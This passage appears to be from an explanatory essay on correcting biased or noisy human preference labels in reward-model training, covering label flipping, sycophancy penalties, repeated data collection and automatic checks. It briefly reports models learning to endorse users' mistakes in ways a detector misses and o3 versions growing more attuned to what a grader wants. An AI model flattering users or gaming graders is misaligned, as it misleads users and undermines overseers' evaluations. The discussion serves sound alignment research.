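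These corrections don't remove a shared bias and can strengthen it. In the earlier example, 57% of annotators chose the longer, worse response. A developer who blamed some of the disagreement on slips and applied the same correction would raise that figure to 59%.

Another approach is to find suspicious labels and reverse them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used reward models to estimate how strongly each label was supported. The least supported 20% of labels harmed the final reward model, and reversing them improved it. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that conflicted with its model's judgments, which were 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% in a set of summaries. Both times, the language model trained on the changed labels improved more. Many of the original labels must have been wrong, or at least less useful than their opposites.

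However, a model can identify an unusual label more easily than a wrong one. If most annotators favour long answers, the predictions of a reward model trained on their choices will conflict with the labels of the few who judged the content carefully. Removing inconsistent annotators carries a similar risk, as with the PluriHarms ratings. *Secrets of RLHF* also found a risk in the opposite approach of training only on the strongest preferences: the reward model quickly fitted them all by learning superficial patterns.

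A known bias calls for a more specific correction. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from answers that agree with a user's mistake, just large enough to stop optimisation from making agreement more common. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.2 points, the advantage annotators had given those answers. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a strongly optimised model may learn to endorse mistakes in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest sufficient penalty but didn't train a model with it.

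The most direct remedy for missing cases is to collect new comparisons as the model changes. Once training has produced 3,000-word answers, annotators can compare them with shorter ones, and the next reward model can learn that they are too long. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should raise the final gold score in proportion to log k. The calculation assumes that each round works as well as the last and that the new labels are accurate. New comparisons therefore help fill gaps in the data, but they don't correct a bias that annotators bring to every round.

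Automatic checks avoid much of the problem where they are available. A program that checks a mathematical proof isn't influenced by the proof's length or tone, and it doesn't make mistakes through inattention. But automatic checks can also miss cases, as when a programming test never tries an empty input. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of o3 from a run aimed at improving capabilities, the kind of training that relies heavily on automatic checks. Those versions still became more sensitive to what they believed the grader wanted.
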